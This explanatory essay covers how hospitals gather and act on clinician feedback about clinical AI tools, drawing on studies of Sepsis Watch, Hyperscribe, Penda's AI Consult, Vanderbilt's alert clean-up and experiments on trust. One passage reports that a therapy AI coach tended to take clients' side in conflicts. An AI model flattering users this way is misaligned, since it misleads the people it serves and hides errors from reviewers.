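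Anonymity is also difficult to guarantee. To investigate an error, the developers need to know the patient and the time, and anyone with access to the patient record's log can then look up who was using the record. For most reports it is more honest to promise confidentiality, which means that a small team outside the reporter's chain of command knows who made the report but does not tell managers. An anonymous route is still worth keeping for people who do not trust that promise.

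Schwappach and colleagues mention that some contracts between hospitals and vendors of record systems contain "gag clauses", which stop clinicians from sharing screenshots or other information about safety problems. A hospital buying an AI tool should have any such clause removed before signing.

### Two reports for 75 errors

Suppose that 1 in 200 of the 14,910 conversations in Brussels contained a serious error, that clinicians noticed half of these errors, and that they reported 1 in 20 of those. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

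14,910 ÷ 200 ≈ 75 serious errors

75 × 1/2 ≈ 37 noticed

37 × 1/20 ≈ 2 reported

The hospital would receive about two reports in five months, and a manager could easily conclude that the assistant was almost flawless. If each error has the same 1 in 40 chance of being both noticed and reported, there is a 15% chance that the hospital would receive no reports.

Two reports could just as well come from a much safer tool. If there were only four serious errors, and clinicians noticed two and reported both, the hospital would also get two reports. Counting reports would not reliably show whether the tool had got worse, either. If the number of errors doubled to 150, the hospital would still receive two reports or fewer about 27% of the time.

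The rate of 1 in 20 may be too low. About half of the Swiss physicians who had seen an incident said they had reported it formally. At that rate the hospital would get about 19 reports for its 75 errors, which still leaves three-quarters of them unreported. The Australian study suggests that 1 in 20 could also be too high. Whichever rate is right, making reporting easier would not help with the half of the errors that go unnoticed.

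A fall in reports is weak evidence that a tool has improved. Users may have stopped reporting because they got used to the errors, because nobody answered, or because they no longer use the tool. Usage logs can identify those who stopped using it. In Brussels, 5 of the 28 pilot physicians stopped after trying the assistant, and in hospital-wide use 561 of the 1,028 users returned to it at least once a week. The other 467 might not have needed it, or might have found a mistake in its output. The logs don't record the reason, but the hospital can use them to decide whom to phone.

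### Reading a sample

Instead of waiting for reports, experts can review a sample of the tool's output. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) describes such a review at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model gave clinicians advice on their notes. Physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records and found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of these cases the harmful advice ended up in the final notes, so the clinicians probably hadn't recognised it as harmful and wouldn't have reported it.

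The reviewers also found 118 cases in which clinicians fully removed a risk from their first notes after getting the tool's advice. Incident reports would not normally capture these benefits. Clinicians left their notes unchanged after 62% of visits. A usage log could have supplied that number, but somebody had to read the records to see whether the clinicians had been right to ignore the advice.

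Reading every output of a busy tool is impractical, and people are bad at watching for rare errors. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even highly motivated people struggled to stay vigilant for more than half an hour. It also describes a system at Grow Therapy, an American company whose AI coach talks to therapy clients between sessions. Over ten months, a separate language model scored all of the roughly 350,000 conversations for qualities such as safety and empathy. Clinicians then read some of them, concentrating on safety events, low scores and unusually long conversations. They also read a random sample of conversations that the model had not flagged.

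The reviewers found problems that users would have been unlikely to report. The coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people, and a client who enjoys being agreed with has no reason to complain. A doctor might be equally pleased with an assistant that endorses a wrong first diagnosis. The reviewers also found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services.

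Clinicians confirmed that a conversation was poor about four times as often when the model had flagged it. That makes flags a good way to save reviewers' time, but it does not mean that they catch most of the problems. Scult and colleagues do not give the underlying rates, so take invented ones with the same ratio:

| Per 100,000 conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,000 | 95,000 |
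| Share that are poor | 8% | 2% |
| Poor conversations | 400 | 1,900 |

Here more than four-fifths of the poor conversations are among those the model did not flag. A hospital that read only flagged conversations would not learn this, which is why the random sample matters. Scult and colleagues say that flagging captured a substantial proportion of the concerns, but nobody can check this without the rates. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises it.

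Griot and colleagues also recommend random sampling, along with automated checks. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of them Google employees, similarly doubt that complaints and serious incidents are enough on their own (*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, 2026).

A modest sample can be enough. If 1 in 200 conversations contains a serious error, reading 600 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming the reviewers recognise it. At five minutes each, that is 50 hours of work, or a little over two hours a week for five months. If the reviewers find no serious errors, the hospital can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 1 in 200, which it could not conclude from simply receiving no reports for five months.

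For a tool that sends alerts, the sample must also include patients who got no alert. The hospital has to decide who may read the records. To protect patients' anonymity, the Brussels team classified conversations by title and first message and did not look at the assistant's answers, so it could not tell from that analysis how often the answers were wrong. Grow Therapy lets only designated reviewers and the client's own therapist read a conversation.

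Reviewers can also be wrong, because charts are incomplete. Users in the Brussels pilot reported only one hallucination, a statement that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient. It appeared nowhere in the notes, but the physician who reported it added that it was true. A reviewer with only the chart would have concluded that the tool had made it up, so reviewers should be able to ask the treating clinician before they decide.

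## Acting on feedback and telling users what was done

Hospitals can collect plenty of feedback and change very little. Staff at Mass General Brigham read every override comment, but Brigham and Women's Hospital, which is part of the same system, hardly ever retires an alert. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people there who receive, design or oversee alerts. Every month the IT team reviews the alerts that clinicians almost never accept and takes some of them back to the committees that approved them, but the committees are often unwilling to give them up. The hospital has thousands of alerts and retires at most two a month, so removing 1,000 would take more than 40 years.

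Acting on feedback means sorting the reports, finding the cause of each problem, choosing a change, testing it, releasing it and telling users. A committee that asked for an alert should not have the final say on whether it stays. Hospitals could also give each alert an expiry date, so that someone has to make the case for keeping it.

### Which problems to fix first

Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) got its clinicians to help clear out poor alerts. In 2020 its 419 alerts appeared about 488,000 times a week, and clinicians accepted 1.5% of them. One alert prompted anaesthetists to counsel patients about losing weight while the patients were under anaesthetic, according to VUMC (2020). The hospital set up a programme called Clickbusters, with a golden mouse trophy for the winners, and invited doctors, nurses and pharmacists to pick an alert, work out what was wrong with it and propose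 a fix.

McCoy, Russo and colleagues, in *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*, explain how the team ranked the alerts by the burden they put on staff:

burden = times the alert appeared + 10 × times a clinician overrode it as a pop-up

The flu-vaccination alerts scored 39,740 + 10 × 6,681 = 106,550. An alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in small children, scored 4,398.

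In two rounds of about three months each, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. They got 10 switched off and 42 changed, and left 32 alone. The programme's sponsors or a clinical committee decided on each proposal, according to VUMC (2022). The hospital's alerts then appeared 71,227 fewer times a week, a drop of about 15%. One alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of these, and a primary care doctor with no certificate in building alerts dealt with it. A hospital with little time should therefore start with the alerts that appear most often.

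The burden score measures nuisance rather than harm. It ranks a rare alert with dangerous advice low, and it cannot account for patients the tool missed. McCoy and colleagues do not report whether patients did better or worse afterwards or whether clinicians paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

A single report of serious harm should be handled before hundreds of complaints about clicks. Hyperscribe, made by the American company Canvas Medical, listens to patient visits and drafts chart entries. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* analyses 107 pieces of feedback on it from September to December 2025. It lists "cross-patient data contamination", with an unclear cause, as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. If one patient's information ended up in another's record even once, that is more urgent than complaints about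 wordy notes. The paper does not explain how often this happened or whether anyone fixed it.

It makes sense to keep two lists of feedback. Anything that could seriously injure a patient goes on the first, and someone who can switch the tool off looks at it the same day. Everything else goes on the second, ranked by a score like Vanderbilt's.

### Finding the cause

One Hyperscribe user reported that the tool had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The software logs each step as it turns a recording into a transcript, then a list of instructions, then chart entries. The developers traced the fault to the step that turns the transcript into instructions, where the prompt given to the language model was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at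 telling speakers apart. Reports of this kind fell to two, but it is unclear which change helped.

Complaints that sound alike can have different causes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes with a language model and warns them of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three separate reasons why its advice came too late:

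| Why the advice came too late | What Penda changed |
|---|---|
| The tool checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, by which time the clinician had often explained the plan | The trigger: the tool now checks each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moves on from it |
| Many clinicians were using the tool at once, which slowed it down | The code: answers now take under three seconds on average |
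| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine | Training: coaches asked them to write notes during the visit |

A report of "too late" could refer to any of the three causes. Penda found the first cause in testing, but learned how slow the tool was only after launch, by shadowing clinicians at every clinic. A better model would not have solved any of these problems.

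The Hyperscribe paper lists 19 outcomes for complaints, although it doesn't make clear whether one outcome can cover several reports. Six were improvements to the software, four were requests for a customised version and two were requests for new features. The other seven were "customer education", meaning the developers considered the tool to be working as designed and explained this to the user. That is sometimes the right response, but five of the seven concerned notes with too much or too little detail, and if several people misunderstand the same thing, the developer should probably change the training or the design as well.

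### What the Hyperscribe figures show

The share of feedback entries that reported errors fell from 78.6% in September to 30.0% in December, while the share that were positive rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. The paper presents this as evidence that the feedback loop works.

A share of entries is not an error rate, because it depends on how many other comments people send. In this invented example the tool does not improve at all:

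| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visits with an error | 110 | 110 |
| Error reports | 11 | 11 |
| Praise and other comments | 3 | 26 |
| Share of entries that report an error | 79% | 30% |

Users simply sent more praise in December. The paper gives neither the number of visits, which is needed to calculate an error rate, nor the number of entries per month. The smallest numbers that fit the percentages are 11 error reports out of 14 entries in September and 6 out of 20 in December. If those are the real numbers, the improvement is five fewer error reports.

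The tool may well have improved. Complaints about skimpy treatment plans almost disappeared after a release in November, and politeness alone would not explain why users stopped making that particular complaint. But the feedback ended in December, so the problem had little time to return. The feedback also came from early adopters, who may be unusually keen.

Canvas also tested seven versions of the software on 823 cases, most of them from real visits. Twenty clinicians wrote marking schemes for the cases, and a language model used the schemes to score the notes.

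| Version | Median score | A quarter of notes scored below |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| More structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Searching the visit section by section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| Newer underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

The median stayed near 84% while the team changed prompts and structure, and rose to about 95% when it moved to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concludes that better models improved quality more than the team's own changes did. Clinicians' feedback on Hyperscribe did not produce those models, so the rise is not evidence that feedback works.

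The result is also not evidence that feedback is useless, because the test could not detect some of the fixes. Each case starts from a written transcript, so the score does not reflect better speech recognition or the new stop button, which the team added because users could not end a paused recording. A fault that affects one note in twenty barely changes the median score, however much it matters to the patient.

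The newer models may also explain part of the fall in error reports, because the paper does not say when clinicians started using them. Canvas could have measured the effect of the fixes by keeping the model the same and releasing the fixes to half of its users first.

Canvas paid for the study. Four of the nine authors work for the company, and the other five are clinicians who helped write the marking schemes. The software is open-source, so outsiders can inspect the fixes, but they have to trust the company's classification of the complaints.

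Still, other developers should copy the practice of running every new version through the same cases before release. Testing cost about $3,600 per version, after the clinicians had spent 919 hours on the marking schemes and other preparation. It can show whether a new model makes things better or worse.

### Penda changes its tool and coaches its clinicians

The first version of AI Consult, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often did not follow its advice even when it was correct. The second version, in January 2025, ran in the background. It showed a green tick if it found nothing wrong, a yellow bell for a moderate concern and, for a serious one, a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge.

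Penda worked with its clinicians to adjust the thresholds for these colours. Early on, the tool gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling all of them would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, because clinicians need these to choose tests and make a diagnosis. It also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics did not offer. Penda made most of these changes by rewriting the prompt and adding examples of what should get each colour, without retraining the model.

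Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their table total 39,579. Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool. In the main part of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in relative terms. The paper's other figures imply that the raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

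In the first month, clinicians with the tool ignored many of its red alerts. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the notes was red. The tool also ran silently for the other clinicians, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference.

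From March, Penda promoted the tool. Colleagues who used it well coached the others, managers discussed real cases in which a red alert had helped, and each clinician with the tool was told how their left-in-red rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

| Reduction in errors with AI Consult | First month, before the coaching | Next seven weeks, with coaching |
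|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

Korom and colleagues see this as evidence for the value of coaching, and it may be, but Penda was also repairing the tool during the first month, when answers were slow and red alerts did not always appear. One infant with low oxygen levels died in that period after the tool produced several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Clinicians also had more practice by March. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time for treatment and 18% for diagnosis.

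The headline reductions of 16% and 13% are therefore the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. Coaching might have helped without the tool, since people who learn that they rank below their colleagues may take more care. Penda could have tested this by coaching some of the other clinicians on the silent alerts it already had for them.

The left-in-red rate is also a risky target. The tool works only from the notes, so a clinician can turn a red alert green by writing more without changing the patient's care. Notes did get longer, and the physicians who counted the errors also had only the notes. Some red alerts should stay red. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that the advice was helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. Penda should use the rate to find alerts and clinicians to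 review more closely, without expecting anyone to get it to zero.

OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses, funded this study and took part in the analysis.

### The later trial

Penda's clinics then hosted a randomised trial from April to July 2025, with funding from the Gates Foundation. Most of the researchers were new, but three Penda employees had also worked on the earlier study. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 clinicians who had AI Consult with 51 who did not. The clinicians had no added incentives to use it. A panel of Kenyan physicians again found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the group with the tool. This suggests the tool does some good without a special campaign.

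The trial does not completely isolate the tool's effect, because it began four days after the earlier study ended and took place at the same clinics plus one more. Some clinicians had probably kept habits they learned from the coaching, and some of those without the tool in the trial may have used it in the earlier study.

The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and death. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in failures, which appears only after a statistical adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one had 329 patients with the tool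 and 24 without), but the adjusted result is still compatible with no effect.

Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because treatment rarely fails in primary care. Most hospitals will never run a trial that large. They can check whether a change has reduced errors in care, as Penda did, but they should not tell staff that it has saved lives.

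### When people want opposite things

Some Hyperscribe users complained that their notes read like transcripts, and others that theirs were too short. Canvas let users write their own instructions with examples of the style they wanted. This is a good solution for matters of taste, but each set of instructions creates a slightly different tool, so a test of the standard version may miss faults in the customized ones.

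Personal settings are less suitable for safety alerts, because people are poor judges of what they tend to overlook. One doctor at the Brigham wanted to see only the alerts they had chosen as useful, but the hospital's safety leaders were so worried about missing an event that they preferred too many alerts to too few.

Clinicians told Khan and Schnipper that they could tolerate false alarms about serious dangers and objected mainly to those about minor ones. A hospital can therefore rank its alerts by seriousness, keep the most serious ones sensitive, and debate thresholds only for the rest. Numbers help with these decisions. For example, if a committee knows that a lower threshold would catch two more patients with sepsis a month but add 60 false alerts, it can decide whether the change is worthwhile and explain its decision to the nurses who asked for fewer alerts.

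Conflicts between hospitals are harder to settle if they all use the same version. One hospital may want a higher threshold because its nurses are overwhelmed, while another relies on the tool to catch patients nobody else is watching. A vendor may refuse to make separate versions because it would have to test and maintain both. Most of the Brigham's alerts came in a bundle from outside vendors. According to Khan and Schnipper, these vendors want a complete set so that nobody can blame them for leaving something out. The hospital could in theory customise some of the alerts but lacked the staff.

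The hospital can still decide who gets an alert, add a check by a nurse or pharmacist, or stop using the tool on a ward where it performs badly. It should also ask the vendor for a written answer with a date, even if the answer is no. Before buying the tool, it can ask which changes the vendor has made for other customers and how long they took.

### Changing a regulated tool

A developer may also need permission to change a tool. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many AI tools, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness usually requires a new application. As the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains, a company can now include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes in it without applying again.

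The current rules are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan must describe the intended changes, their risks, and how the company will develop and test them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

Such a plan best suits feedback that leads to changes a company can foresee, such as retraining a model on scans from new hospitals or adjusting a threshold within set limits. A company is less likely to foresee that nurses will ask for a sepsis tool to cover children, and that change would normally need a new application because it would alter what the tool is for. Companies could use complaints from the pilot to decide what to put in the plan.

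The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Under Article 25, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties, so it should get advice before retraining a purchased product. These rules have the same delayed start for medical devices as the Act's other duties. Meanwhile, under existing device law, a company may need the body that certified its product to approve a significant change.

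Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, argue that companies almost always avoid retraining a tool once it is in use because of the cost of reassessment. Doctors then act as the AI's testers, work out where it raises too many alarms and use it selectively. The paper gives no figures for how often this happens, but the financial incentive to avoid retraining is clear.

Penda could change its tool more freely because Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. Penda could rewrite the prompt within weeks of a complaint, but the regulator did not check whether the new prompt was safe. A physician review of AI Consult, described in the previous section, found actively harmful advice in 7.8% of records, so fast changes need careful testing even where the law does not require it.

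A hospital can still act while a fix awaits regulatory approval. It can retrain staff or send alerts to a different nurse, which usually leaves the device itself unchanged. If the fault is dangerous, the hospital can warn users or switch the tool off until the fix arrives.

### Replying to the people who reported

Replying to everyone who reports a problem takes little effort, but there is little evidence on how often it happens or what it achieves. McCoy and colleagues recommend writing to users individually, since a generic message or survey gets less useful answers, and asking them after a change whether they have noticed a difference. Neither their paper nor the Hyperscribe study reports how many people who complained got a reply. Nurses give a lack of feedback as one reason for not reporting incidents, so failing to reply probably discourages reporting.

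In the invented case, a nurse reported a false sepsis alert after a hip replacement. A useful reply might read: "We found 14 similar alerts on your ward since January. The vendor plans to fix this in June. Until then, please check for recent surgery before you phone the doctor. If you see another one, call Sam on extension 412." The nurse learns that the report was worth making and what to do on the next shift.

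The rest of the ward should get the same information, because other nurses have seen these alerts without reporting them. A notice to everyone also reaches people who reported anonymously. If the hospital decides not to change anything, it should explain why. "Working as designed" is not enough of an explanation for someone who thinks the design is wrong and who may know something the developer does not.

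Hospitals also need to tell clinicians about changes that nobody asked for, such as a new underlying model. Clinicians learn from experience where a tool goes wrong and check those places. A clinician who has learned that the tool sometimes lists a father's illness as the patient's own may keep checking for that error after the developers have fixed it, and miss a new kind of mistake in the list of medicines.

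## Whether feedback builds trust and respects clinicians' agency

Clinicians who get a proper answer to a complaint have a reason to send another. Many people also expect the exchange to make clinicians trust the tool and to respect their agency, meaning their ability to use their own judgement, disagree with the tool and influence how the hospital uses it. Trust and agency are separate, because clinicians could come to trust a tool they are not allowed to refuse, and clinicians with plenty of say could rightly conclude that a tool is bad.

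### Why feedback might build trust

Sendak's team at Duke wanted developers to build trust through relationships and feedback loops, and others give similar advice. For example, Goisauf and colleagues (2025) recommend involving all relevant groups at every stage to make health AI trustworthy. The usual reasoning is that clinicians who take part see someone testing the tool, get to know its developers and see it change in response to their reports.

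Clinicians who know a tool's developers have evidence about the people who made it, in addition to any evidence from seeing the tool tested. Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022), in *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, give the example that someone who trusts a bridge to bear their weight is indirectly trusting the people who designed and built it. They interviewed 20 people, most of whom design or work with software that helps diagnose rare diseases from photographs of patients' faces. The interviewees thought clinicians would have to trust the developers before adopting such a tool.

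Older psychology experiments on human decision-makers provide some support for the idea that people trust a tool more when their reports change it. In these experiments, people trusted a team leader more if the leader considered their input, and less if the leader ignored it. If the same is true of AI tools, a hospital that asks for feedback and does nothing with it could lose trust.

### What clinicians and developers say

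The best interview evidence on a tool in clinical use comes from Duke. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the rapid response nurses who used Sepsis Watch and seven of the emergency physicians the nurses phoned.

The nurses trusted the tool more than the physicians did. The nurses said their trust grew as they saw it pick out patients who turned out to have sepsis, and the project team also gave them figures on its success. Several physicians had specific complaints. One said that every time they ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, they got a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later and learned nothing beyond what they already suspected. Another had at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch.

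The nurses' trust may have come from their closer contact with the developers or from seeing more of the tool's successes. Three of the eight nurses had helped to develop the tool, compared with one of the seven physicians, and the nurses had much more training. A nurse at the screen could also follow successes across the whole department, while a physician got phone calls in the middle of other work, often about patients they had already assessed. Fifteen interviews are not enough to separate these explanations.

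The physicians' lower trust was not necessarily a failure of communication either. The team itself expected most high-risk alerts to be wrong, so physicians had good reason to doubt each one. Those who distrusted an alert still reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner, roughly as the team wanted.

Several physicians said they would trust the model more if someone told them about patients whose sepsis they had missed and the tool had caught. A hospital could easily list these patients, but a fair list would also include those whose sepsis the physician caught and the tool missed.

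For *If You're Going to Trust the Machine*, Winter and Carusi interviewed people who were developing three AI tools for the early diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). The clinicians and developers had to agree on how to label the data and what to compare the software with. Winter and Carusi argue that clinicians who took part in these choices could question the test results, whereas a clinician who had not might trust the tool blindly.

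On this account, involvement is valuable because it teaches clinicians where a tool could be wrong, and it may lower their trust in some cases. But a hospital can involve only a handful of clinicians in labelling data, while hundreds will use the resulting tool and have to rely on what those few tell them. The few may also be too fond of a tool they helped to make.

Hallowell and colleagues report that the study is based on seven interviews, all with people involved in building the tools. At Duke, the department's leaders invited the participants, and the researchers belonged to the organisation that ran the project. Even with better samples, interviews can only show what people believe affects their trust. A nurse may sincerely say that meeting the developers made her trust the tool, when she would have come to trust it anyway after using it for a month.

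Surveys about imaginary tools can also mismeasure trust. Hallowell and colleagues criticise one that treated doctors' intention to follow a made-up risk calculator as a sign of trust. A doctor can follow advice from a tool they distrust, especially if the survey gives them too little information about the patient to disagree.

### Experiments on correcting and adjusting a model

Experiments can test whether giving feedback changes trust, because the researchers decide who gives it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan had 153 online workers check a system that supposedly found human faces in photographs, though the researchers had drawn the boxes around the faces themselves. Everyone judged whether the system had got each of 90 images right, over three rounds. About half also had to correct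 its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones, and believed that the system would learn from these corrections between rounds.

The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest. People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. The researchers had expected people to trust it more if it improved after their corrections, but detected no difference in trust between those who saw it improve and those who saw it get worse. The effect of making corrections was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust scores.

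Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remembered the mistakes better because they had spent time fixing them. This is plausible for clinicians too, since someone who opens a feedback form only when the tool fails will spend more effort on its failures than on its successes. But unlike the people in this experiment, clinicians can usually choose whether to give feedback.

The result looks less solid after three further experiments by the same team. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports that the first, which used the faces again with 107 people, separately varied whether participants corrected the boxes and whether they believed the system was learning. Neither made a statistically significant difference to trust. Participants who corrected the boxes had a worse view of how the system had changed over time,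 although its accuracy was 80% throughout. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so this was not an independent replication.

In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 students checked software that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. Some could change the list of words the software treated as important. Again, feedback had no detectable effect on trust. The paper's abstract still states that feedback lowered trust in tasks with an objectively correct answer, but the trust scores in the new experiments do not support this.

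In the textbook experiments, participants thought the software was more accurate in the last round than in the first, although its accuracy never changed. Even those who gave no feedback thought so. If a hospital asks users whether a tool has improved since the last update, they may therefore say yes even if it hasn't changed.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) found in *No Explainability without Accountability* that feedback can raise trust. They asked 180 online workers to judge software that sorted emails into "hockey" and "baseball". The software was right about three-quarters of the time. Some people could correct or confirm its answer, some could suggest which words it should look for, and some could do neither. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which listed the three words that had most influenced the answer.

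People who could give feedback trusted the software more, and those who saw explanations trusted it less, mainly because the highlighted words showed how poor it was. Frustration followed the same pattern:

| Share who said they would be frustrated using the software | No feedback | Could correct the answer | Could suggest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

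Explaining a weak tool to people who could do nothing about it had the worst result. A nurse who gets a good fact sheet but has nobody to report problems to is in roughly the same position.

The researchers repeated the experiment with another 180 people and software that was about 95% accurate. This time feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. But people who were asked to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the software less than people who were neither asked for suggestions nor shown an explanation. People seem to dislike being asked for detailed help when the software's output isn't explained to them.

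The two teams' results are hard to reconcile. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that feedback harms trust when people correct plain errors, but not when they adapt a system to their own way of thinking. But in Smith-Renner's first experiment, correcting the software's answers raised trust, even though whether an email is about hockey or baseball is also a plain fact. Effort may matter more, since choosing between two labels is easier than redrawing boxes.

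The results agree better on perceived accuracy. In the experiment with the weaker software, people who suggested words rated it as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, but they trusted it more. Giving detailed feedback apparently made them notice its faults and still like it better. It would be odd for a hospital to want clinicians to trust software more while rating it less accurate.

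It is even stranger because nobody had used their feedback. The participants knew that the software would not change while they were working and believed that someone would add their suggestions afterwards. The promise alone was enough to raise trust. (When the researchers later applied the suggestions, they did improve the software, by 7 to 10 percentage points.)

People are also more willing to use a model if they can adjust its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to predict how well school students had done in a maths test, and paid them more for better predictions. Participants could use their own estimates or those of a statistical model, which was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The first study had 288 participants. Of those who had to accept the model's estimates unchanged, 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those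 who could adjust each estimate by up to 10 percentiles.

A second study, with 816 people, varied how much they could adjust:

| Largest change allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions by two percentiles persuaded almost as many of them to use it as letting them adjust by ten, even though two is a trivial correction to a model that is typically off by 17.5. People who could adjust the model also made better predictions on average, because more of them used it and it was more accurate than they were. If the model had been less accurate than its users, letting them adjust it slightly would have made their predictions worse by persuading more of them to use it.

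None of these experiments involved clinicians at work. Most participants were online workers who spent less than half an hour on a task with no patients, and none could talk to a developer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about relationships between developers and clinicians. They do show that asking for feedback does not always build trust, and that people's trust can rise for reasons unrelated to how good the tool is.

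A hospital could fairly easily design a direct test. It would randomly assign some wards to get personal replies to their reports and regular meetings with the developers, and give the others only a reporting form. It would then compare how often clinicians in each group followed the tool when it was right and when it was wrong.

### The right amount of trust

Comparing only how much the clinicians trusted the tool would be a mistake, because more trust can lead to worse decisions. Take an invented tool that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Assume that clinicians who reject a wrong output decide correctly, and that those who reject a right output decide wrongly. The hospital tries either a promotional campaign or a series of meetings about the tool's known errors:

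| Per 100 cases | Before | After the campaign | After the meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that clinicians follow (of 80) | 60 | 66 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs that clinicians follow (of 20) | 10 | 18 | 4 |
| All outputs followed | 70 | 84 | 76 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 68 | 88 |

Clinicians follow the tool most often after the campaign, but they make slightly worse decisions than before. A survey of trust would probably still favour the campaign. The meetings produce calibrated trust, meaning that clinicians follow the tool more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Sandhu and colleagues similarly want hospitals to "optimize rather than maximize trust", so that clinicians stay somewhat sceptical.

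Studies with health professionals often measure trust or confidence, which are easier to measure than calibration. *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026) asked professionals who work on reducing heart risk to use AI summaries when planning patients' physical activity. They rated their trust in the summaries at 4.27 out of 5 on average, and those who trusted the summaries more were also more confident in their plans. Whether that confidence is good depends on whether the summaries were right. Some participants also worried about misplaced trust, and one thought AI could make sports scientists "a little bit lazier".

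A development team can similarly misjudge its own work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows developers who expected clinicians to demand detailed explanations of a model's output. The clinicians were content with a graph of its predictions for successive five-second periods. When the graph differed from their own assessment, one reacted with "My first thought is: what did I miss?" The team took this reaction as a sign that it had found a form of explanation that let clinicians trust the predictions.

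Looking again helps when the model has detected something the clinician missed. When the model is wrong, looking again takes time and may lead a good clinician to abandon a correct judgement. The team would need to know how often each happens before counting this trust as a success.

Clinicians can also trust a tool because it agrees with them. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of AI treatment recommendations, five participants, mostly the more experienced ones, judged the AI by whether it recommended what they would have done. If clinicians complain mainly when a tool disagrees with them, and developers keep adjusting it until the complaints stop, the tool may end up repeating what clinicians already think. Developers should check what happened to the patient before counting a disagreement as an error.

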